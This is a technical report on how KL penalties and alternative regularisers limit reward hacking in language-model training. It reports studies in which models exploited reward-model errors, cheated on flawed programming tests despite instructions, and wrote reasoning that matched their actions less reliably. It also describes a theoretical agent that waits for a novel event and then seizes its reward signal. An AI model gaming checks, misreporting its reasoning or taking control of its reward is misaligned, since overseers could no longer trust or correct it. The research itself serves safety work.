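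They are more worried about training with a fixed divergence target, as in the adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. If the divergence is fixed, the policy can offset more extreme exploits by making them rarer or by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the reward from exploits is large, lowering quality loses less reward than making exploits rarer, so they expect true utility to end up near the reference level. This part of the argument is informal.

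A bounded reward rules out unlimited reward at a small divergence. Many recipes for reasoning models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But a bounded error can still change behaviour greatly, since an error of 0.5 was enough to take a behaviour from 0.1% to 96% at β = 0.05. Bounding a reward can also distort it. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with bounded rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the bound, however large.

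Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, lowering β raises true utility without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. In their example, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. It makes errors only on responses of middling quality, but those errors spread more widely than quality does. Nearly all of the very highest scores therefore go to middling responses, and choosing by score never finds the best ones.

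### Measurements of reward models

Whether heavy tails matter in practice depends on the reward models developers use. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The result on Llama's text matters more because a real reference model writes language rather than random tokens.

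Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so a search was also run for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Here the penalty works as intended, because the sequence is gibberish that Llama would almost never write.

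These tests covered two models that are now old, and the search could reach only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Later evidence points the same way but is also narrow. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits bell curves to the top fifth of scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, on attempts at competition mathematics. The fit was close in all nine additional cases tested, even though the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied the failure experimentally, they created heavy tails by transforming rewards or adding noise to them. (They also propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which at order 2 would put the rise from one in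 a million to 1% at 4.6 nats instead of 0.08.)

The measured models therefore give little reason to expect the infinite version of the failure in ordinary RLHF. Rewards tied to the outside world, such as an agent's trading profits, are a more likely source of heavy tails. Light tails alone don't explain why researchers see true quality fall as the proxy reward rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility depend on each other, so that responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

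### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

So far this report has treated the reference model as a fixed standard of acceptable behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions that standard. Developers would like to keep a policy close to people they trust, but the reference model only predicts people, and staying close to it doesn't guarantee that the policy will behave like the people they trust.

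Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but a predictor of that person's behaviour gives it a probability of 1%. The prediction is nearly perfect, since the person's divergence from the predictor is only 0.01 nats. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

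The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. A cautious predictor shouldn't rule out an action just because it has never seen the person in that situation. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. It starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, with the weight halving for each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis as a program. It then adjusts the weights as data comes in.

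For any hypothesis about the person, there is a variant with one extra instruction, to start maximising reward when a certain event happens. Until the event happens, both predict the same behaviour, so past data cannot distinguish them. The predictor gives the variant less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the predictor still assigns the switch a probability of at least 1 in 2^100, so switching incurs a divergence of at most 100 × ln 2, about 69 nats.

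That 69 nats covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, because after the switch the predictor assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing. Long reasoning alone can accumulate more divergence than that. The bound is lower for events and reward functions with short descriptions, and "maximise the sum of future rewards" has a very short one. If the surest way to get high reward is to take control of the reward signal, an agent could wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then take control, even though no human in the data would.

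More data helps very slowly. Simple events stop being novel once they have occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest novel event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an idealised predictor that no computer can run, and it holds only if the agent is clever enough to find the strategy and near-maximal reward is bad for people. It is also another existence result, so it doesn't show that gradient-based training would find the policy.

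Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the reference model. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. In their attempts with a fixed β, either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore built a hard limit into the network of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence over a 256-token episode.

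When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the transcript showed two people being silent, so Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably, but it still used most of the allowed divergence trying to do so.

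In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to picking out about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the policy had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence was the same, the 10-nat agent gave empty responses about as often as before and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at total divergence rather than divergence per token.

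This experiment shows that a policy can add to its KL divergence once, by starting an unlikely pattern, and then follow that pattern with almost no further divergence. A β that was too small can't explain the result, because the experiment set a hard limit on the divergence. But a rude teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't show that reward-maximising strategies are generally simple.

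Their proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference. The new reference gives each action the lowest probability it has under any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the trusted person. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives each 50%, the new reference gives them 50% and 30%. The remaining 20% is the probability of stopping to ask a human for help. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given divergence of this reference is then at least as close to the person, and an action the person would never take keeps a probability of zero.

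Requests for help become rarer over time. However, nobody knows how to compute this reference at a practical scale, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that holding an AI system close to human behaviour could keep it from exceeding human ability.

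### Quantilization and what it guarantees

The best theoretical case for staying near a trusted source comes from quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the source's actions, ranked by proxy reward, in proportion to how often the source takes them. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the key safety property that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source.

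If no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the expected harm can't be more than ten times the source's, however badly the reward is specified. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that the most important part of Taylor's work is the proof that no other strategy does better when developers have a safe source but know nothing about the costs except that they are never negative.

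The KL penalty resembles quantilization, but quantilization caps the ratio of new to original probability for every action, while KL limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its source. For an act that the source commits once in a million times, the table compares the highest frequency possible under each kind of limit.

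| Divergence | Quantilizer | Any policy within the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 nats (q = 0.1) | 0.001% | 20% |
| 4.6 nats (q = 0.01) | 0.01% | 38% |

With a bounded reward, the KL penalty also caps how much more likely a response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. Matching a quantilizer's cap of 10 requires a β of 0.43. At β = 0.05 the cap is 485 million, too large to protect against an act that starts with a probability of one in a million. The comparison with quantilization therefore supports much stronger penalties than most published recipes use.

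MIRI notes that quantilization depends heavily on the choice of trusted source and performs poorly in repeated games. If some harm takes three successive actions, each with a 1% chance under the source, the source causes it once in a million attempts. Quantilizing each action separately with q = 0.1 could raise each chance to 10% and the combined chance to one in a thousand. Choosing a source is also harder with language models because, as one commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out, they are trained on a great deal of fiction, which skews their model of human behaviour.

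The guarantee also assumes that the proxy reward may leave out costs but not benefits. Carey proves that if the proxy can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited costs, only imitating the source has a guarantee. In his experiments on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilizers stayed near the demonstrations, which reduced reward hacking, and they did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the proxy. But they clearly beat imitation on only one task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two.

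Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of a quantilizer, which keeps only actions whose reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings true utility back to the source's average, although the limit on harm remains.

### Sentences and plans

Some people hope that keeping changes in probability small will prevent wild solutions. They can argue that an agent that has learned to repair programs by editing them won't suddenly take over the machine that grades its work, because nothing like that has been probable or rewarded before. The objection is that the penalty constrains the sentences a model writes but not the plans those sentences carry out.

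The objection is wrong if taken literally, because the penalty measures the divergence of the whole response, including any plan carried out in it. A plan therefore adds a lot of divergence if the reference model assigns a low probability to every step. If a plan takes ten decisions, and the reference model gives each one a probability of 1% even after the previous ones have been made, always following the plan adds 46 nats.

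But many bad plans are unlikely only at the start. Once a model has written that it will alter the test, altering it is the natural next step, even for the reference model. If the opening decision has a probability of 1%, always following such a plan adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, however many steps come after it. The silent teacher followed this pattern. So the penalty discourages strategies that stay strange throughout, as its defenders believe, but it only weakly discourages a harmful plan that reads naturally after one bad decision.

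Such plans require even less divergence in long tasks, which offer more places to begin. Suppose an agent has 50 separate opportunities to start cheating, and the reference model takes each one 1% of the time. The reference model then cheats at least once in 39% of tasks. A policy that cheats in every task, but otherwise behaves as the reference model does when it cheats, has a divergence of only 0.93 nats.

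## What happens to reward hacking under a KL penalty

Only experiments can show whether models trained under a KL penalty hack their rewards, because arithmetic shows only what the penalty permits. These experiments must compare the proxy reward with some measure of the true reward, and asking people to judge responses throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human preferences.

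### The rise and fall of the true reward

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, or "gold reward". The researchers used this gold model to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then used its choices to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

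At first both scores rose. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the proxy reward kept climbing, but the gold reward levelled off and then fell. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, and set the initial model's gold reward to zero. In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward closely followed

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a reflects the gains from early training, and b reflects how quickly errors in the proxy reduce them. By this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero when d is 2.7 times that value, or at 7.4 times the divergence. With invented values of 0.4 for a and 0.15 for b, the gold reward would peak at 0.79 after 28 nats and return to zero at 207 nats.

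The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and its gold reward followed d × (a − b × d), with different constants. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

One of the questions asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the response with the best proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. But single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and at n = 30,000 the gold score for this question was back up to 0.55.

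Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. A reward model might learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold reward, but by less than the proxy score. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Larger and smaller policies reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

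The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a coefficient β that serves the same purpose as in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula deserves less confidence than the general shape.

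How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a bound on the true gain from M comparisons and a divergence of K nats:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K matches the earlier bell-curve example, in which a divergence of 8 nats moved the policy by 4 standard deviations. The other part caps the bound at a level that depends on the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the bound stops rising once the divergence reaches 13.3 nats, and ten times as much data would raise that limit by only 2.3 nats.

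The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which isn't true of real rewards. But when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted scaling explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't apply this work's budget of 13 nats to a PPO run.

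### When the penalty works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, at several strengths, the policies had a higher proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the proxy became more misleading. The penalised policies also stopped diverging sooner. The researchers concluded that the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

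They also warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They had mostly kept PPO's default settings, and they tested the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size, both 1.2 billion parameters. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

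Stopping early is still useful. Outside such an experiment, developers can't measure the gold reward, so they don't know when it has peaked. A penalty at least makes the policy settle at some point, but whether it does so before or after the peak depends on β, the scale of the rewards and the quality of the reward model.

Later results suggest that the penalty can do more than early stopping does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on how often a judge preferred the model's responses during training. The 3-billion-parameter model still won 52.8% of comparisons with a KL penalty, against 44.2% with no regularisation, and the two smaller models also did better with the penalty. A penalty that worked only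 as a form of early stopping should have added little to these runs, so the 2022 finding holds for its own setup but not as a general rule.

### Cheating on tests with and without the penalty

In Gao's experiments, the policy exploited unplanned errors. In *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained two larger open models, Olmo-3-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B, on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests that graded the programs had three known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but a program that passed by exploiting one still earned the full reward.

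The models learned to exploit the flaws both with and without the KL penalty. This happened in three runs of Olmo with different random seeds, and in Qwen under the same settings. With the penalty, the reasoning the models wrote before answering was a less reliable guide to what they then did.

In these runs β was 0.02, and the penalty contributed roughly 2% to 3% of the loss. That share is a poor guide to how strongly the penalty restrained the models, since Golechha and colleagues cite earlier work in which a share of 1% was enough to limit what a model explored. The log-odds rule is a better guide. When a reward is either full or zero, GRPO usually divides it by the group's standard deviation, which leaves a gap of at least 2 between passing and failing. At β = 0.02, a gap of 2 shifts the log-odds by 100, while a behaviour that starts at one in a million responses needs a shift of only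 about 14 to reach half of them. A penalty this size could not have outweighed the reward for cheating, even though the reference was the model from before it learned to cheat.

The penalised model did score lower on other tasks that tested for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training, but the penalty alone can't account for the low score. In a further run, the researchers kept the penalty and also slightly reduced the reward whenever the model's reasoning did not match its behaviour. That model scored high for misalignment, like the one trained without a penalty. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may internalise misbehaviour more deeply if it reasons openly about cheating while it learns to cheat. The further run doesn't prove this explanation, because it changed the reward as well.

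The setup also made cheating unusually attractive, because the same three exploits worked on every problem and honest attempts earned almost nothing. A penalty of the same size might reduce cheating more where honest attempts also earn reward, because the reward gap would be smaller. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

### Why critics call the penalty both too weak and too strict

Researchers who want to replace the KL penalty give seemingly contradictory reasons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that it restricts the policy too much. Both can be right, because the penalty can restrict a harmless change more than a harmful one. In the earlier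 examples, a harmless spelling habit added far more divergence than a steep rise in a harmful act.

Huang and colleagues address the weakness with chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over the policy's responses, then subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The table gives both divergences for changes from earlier examples.

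| Change from the reference model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery rises from 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| A harmful act rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| One of two spellings rises from 50% to 99%, on 100 occasions | 64 | about 10^29 |

Measured by chi-squared divergence, the harmful act is a far larger change than the rise in flattery, whereas measured by KL it is a smaller one. A chi-squared penalty also limits the failure that heavy-tailed rewards can cause, because the average reward can't rise by more than the reward's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. But it is even stricter than KL on harmless changes of style, which multiply over a whole response into an enormous penalty.

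### What a chi-squared penalty changes

Huang and colleagues' method changes one line of DPO so that the penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, this mixed penalty lets a response become at most roughly 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was originally. At β = 0.05 that is a factor of about 20, compared with 485 million under the KL penalty alone.

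Under the KL penalty at this β, the unwanted behaviour rose from 0.1% to 96% of responses. The same error in the reward would raise it to only 0.9% under the mixed penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a choice among four responses. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise gives a worthless response. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the training data, so the reward model may swap their values. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. With the mixed penalty, the policy gives the safe response 93% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.47.

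A larger β would also improve the KL-penalised policy here. At β = 0.2, it gives the safe response 83% of the time and earns about 0.42. But the case against KL holds even when β is well chosen. Huang and colleagues let each method use its best value and show that, as n grows, DPO's loss relative to the safe response shrinks exponentially more slowly than their method's.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared divergence by another route. They count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of the reference model. Reward hacking then means that training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. If the correlation is r, and each reward is measured in its own standard deviations under the reference model, they prove that

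true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

If r is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 1 standard deviation, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At a chi-squared divergence of 100, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 6 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any gain in the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty in RLHF has no such guarantee.

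They compared the penalties in RLHF, where a large reward model again stood in for the true reward, and in two simulations with hand-written proxy rewards. In one simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars on a road and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, its cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely. In the other, the policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the drug's price. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five random seeds, in thousands for the two simulations.

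| Training | RLHF | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | same as on actions | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | same as on actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |

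Laidlaw and colleagues gave the KL baseline a fair chance by trying a wider range of strengths for it than for chi-squared and using the best result for each. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence of a better policy. However, the chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and did well over a wider range of strengths. This matters in practice because developers don't have the true reward and so can't use it to pick the best strength.

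Having a penalty mattered much more than the choice of penalty. Without one, the RLHF policy ended up performing far worse than the reference model. With a KL penalty, it ended up performing better than the reference model, so the penalty prevented reward hacking by this definition.

The penalties' results differ most in the insulin simulation because the penalties compare different things. The standard penalty compares the actions the policies choose in each situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference on that measure, yet the patients' blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there, which they estimate with an extra network trained to tell the two policies' experiences apart. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot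 that gives one response to one prompt, but not for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models on multi-step tasks.

A stronger penalty can also make drift harder to correct. When the model that shows the unwanted behaviour 96% of the time became the reference for a corrective round, training with the KL penalty still reduced the behaviour to 0.1%. With the same β and rewards, the mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues would reduce it only to about two-thirds of responses, because good responses are now rare and the penalty limits how fast rare responses can become more common. The choice of reference model therefore matters more under a stronger penalty.

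### Penalising responses that look unusual to the reward model

Miao and colleagues want a penalty that ignores harmless changes in wording. They first train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short list of numbers. InfoRM is trained to keep information that helps predict people's preferences and discard the rest. In this compressed space, responses from the SFT model form a cluster. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far outside the cluster, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed within it.

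Their penalty grows with a response's Mahalanobis distance from the cloud, which measures distance relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. If responses have a standard deviation of 5 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units is 0.4 standard deviations in the first direction but 4 in the second. If the cloud follows a bell curve in both directions, fewer than one normal response in 2,000 would lie that far out. The researchers count a response as an outlier when the probability of a normal response lying at least as far out is below a threshold such as 1%. They use the share of outliers to tune the penalty or decide when to stop training.

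Unlike KL, this penalty lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the compressed representation stays typical. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM did better than a standard reward model, and adding the penalty improved results further. These results alone don't show that KL is too restrictive, since a KL penalty with too high a β would hold back any policy.

The method also depends on the reward model detecting what has gone wrong. If InfoRM discards a feature because labellers' choices did not depend on it, the policy can change that feature without moving away from the cloud, so a harmful act that labellers never saw could escape the penalty. A KL penalty would at least reflect the change in probability, however small.

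### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues drop the requirement that the policy stay close to a reference model. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to a response causes a large jump in its score. True quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a policy's score is more likely to reflect it on a flatter part of the proxy reward.

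Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steeply the reward changes as the network's parameters change. At each step, the training code computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to find the direction in which the slope gets steeper, and adjusts the update away from that direction. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

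The table compares the methods on two tasks. The instruction-following columns show how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response. The mathematics columns show true accuracy on school problems after training with a small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer, but policies could still fool it.

| Regularisation | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
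|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

For the instruction-following task, the researchers tuned the strength of each method, including the KL baseline, at each model size. Gradient regularisation still did better than the baseline at all three sizes. It also beat a KL penalty with reference resets. Its lead over the KL baseline was under 2 percentage points for the two smaller models, and GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

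In the mathematics task, the larger model's accuracy collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularisation, and the researchers saw policies add stray brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The gradient grew as the hacking began, which supports their account. Both the KL penalty and gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, but accuracy was lower with the KL penalty. When a fixed rule replaced the judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%.

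The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that responses vary continuously, but text consists of separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy could be wrong over a broad, flat region. Their method might then lead the policy there, and the error would not show up in the gradient. Gradient regularisation also has no reference model, so nothing in it pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour. If the reward doesn't cover some aspect of that behaviour, such as honesty in a model trained on mathematics, the method gives no assurance that training will preserve it.

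## How small steps add up when the reference model is replaced

A fixed reference model limits how far a penalised policy can move. Some developers instead reset the reference to the current policy at the end of a stage, or every few hundred steps. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the next stage can move the model just as far again.

### N stages at β equal one stage at β/N

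In a single stage, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales. If the next stage takes that policy as its reference and keeps the same reward and β, it multiplies by the same factor again. After N stages, the original probabilities have been multiplied by

exp(N × reward/β) = exp(reward / (β/N))

which is the factor for one stage at β/N. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result in their work on gradient regularisation. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore end where one stage at β = 0.01 would.

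*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same algebra to change the strength of the KL penalty without further training. It raises the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's to a power λ, multiplies the result by the original probability, and rescales. This gives the model that training at β/λ would have produced. With λ = N, a developer could in principle preview the result of N identical stages after running only the first.

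In an earlier example, a reward model gave 0.5 too much reward to a behaviour that appeared in 0.1% of responses. At β = 0.2, one stage of training raised its frequency to 1.2%. The table shows how the frequency changes over four such stages, each using the previous stage's model as its reference.

| Stage | Frequency afterwards | Divergence from the stage's own reference | Divergence from the original model |
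|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 2 | 13% | 0.20 nats | 0.51 nats |
| 3 | 64% | 0.72 nats | 3.80 nats |
| 4 | 96% | 0.29 nats | 6.43 nats |

A developer who checked each stage against its own reference would never see a divergence above 0.72 nats. The four figures add up to only 1.2 nats, far below the true divergence from the original model. If the original model had remained the reference, the behaviour would have stayed at 1.2%.

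In the Gaussian example, the same gap can grow without limit. The reward rises by 0.2 for each unit of flattery and β is 0.05, so one stage moves the policy 4 units, at a divergence of 8 nats. Five stages with resets move it 20 units. The divergences recorded at each stage add up to 40 nats, but the divergence from the original model is 20²/2, or 200 nats. After N stages, the recorded total is 8N nats and the divergence from the original model is 8N² nats.

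With a fixed reference, the policy would stay 4 units from it, at a KL divergence of 8 nats. Under the original penalty, the five-stage model would score worse than the starting model, since moving 20 units adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the penalty. Training doesn't register this loss because each stage measures the penalty from a new reference.

### When the rewards differ

Developers usually change the reward or the data between stages. Each stage then shifts the log-odds between two responses by that stage's reward gap divided by its β. These shifts add up, so a later stage can cancel an earlier shift with an equal and opposite one.

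Suppose there are 25 stages at β = 0.05, and the reward in each stage favours the rare behaviour by 0.02. Each stage shifts the log-odds by 0.4, for a total of 10, which is enough to take the behaviour from 0.1% to 96%. If each stage's error were instead equally likely to be +0.02 or −0.02, independently of the others, the total shift would have a standard deviation of 2, and an upward shift of that size would leave the behaviour below 1%. Errors shared by every stage, such as a consistent preference for flattery among the people who give feedback, therefore matter most over many stages.

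A fixed reference prevents this accumulation, but it can also erase useful learning. If each stage runs to its optimum against the original model, the end point depends only on the last reward, so anything useful that earlier stages taught disappears along with their drift. A model that learned mathematics in one stage and politeness in the next would gradually lose its mathematics, unless the second reward also covered mathematics or training stopped early. Replacing the reference preserves both the useful learning and the drift.

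### What the calculation assumes

The β/N result holds only if every stage reaches its optimum and the network can represent that optimum. It also assumes that the reward model's scores stay the same, but developers may retrain the reward model on new comparisons. The Gaussian example uses a reward that rises without limit, whereas most real rewards level off and no behaviour can appear in more than 100% of responses.

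Stages that stop early move the model less than the formula predicts, but the Gaussian example shows that this doesn't make frequent resets safer over a training run of fixed length. The table gives the position after 500 gradient steps, with the same step size as before.

| Reference model | Distance from the original | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original throughout | 4 units | 8 nats |
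| Reset every 50 steps | 37 units | 682 nats |
| Reset every 5 steps | 90 units | 4,094 nats |
| No penalty | 100 units | 5,000 nats |

The KL penalty has zero gradient immediately after the reference model is reset to the current model, so resetting it after every gradient step would remove the penalty's effect, whatever the value of β.

### Why developers replace the reference anyway

A fixed reference eventually stops progress, which is useful when the reward is unreliable, but developers often see this as an obstacle when a program can check the answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes the Skywork-OR1 team's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a KL penalty in the loss, the policy's divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero and its scores on competition mathematics levelled off. The team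 removed the penalty, as *DAPO* had.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers kept the KL penalty but replaced the reference model during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, over eight consecutive runs that took about 16,000 GPU hours. They found that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss as training went on, shrinking the policy updates.

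This is surprising because their β was only 0.0001. One possible cause is that they used the K3 estimator, which can be enormous on a single token. If the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the policy gives it 0.001%, K3 is about 50,000, so the penalty on that token is about 5 even at this β.

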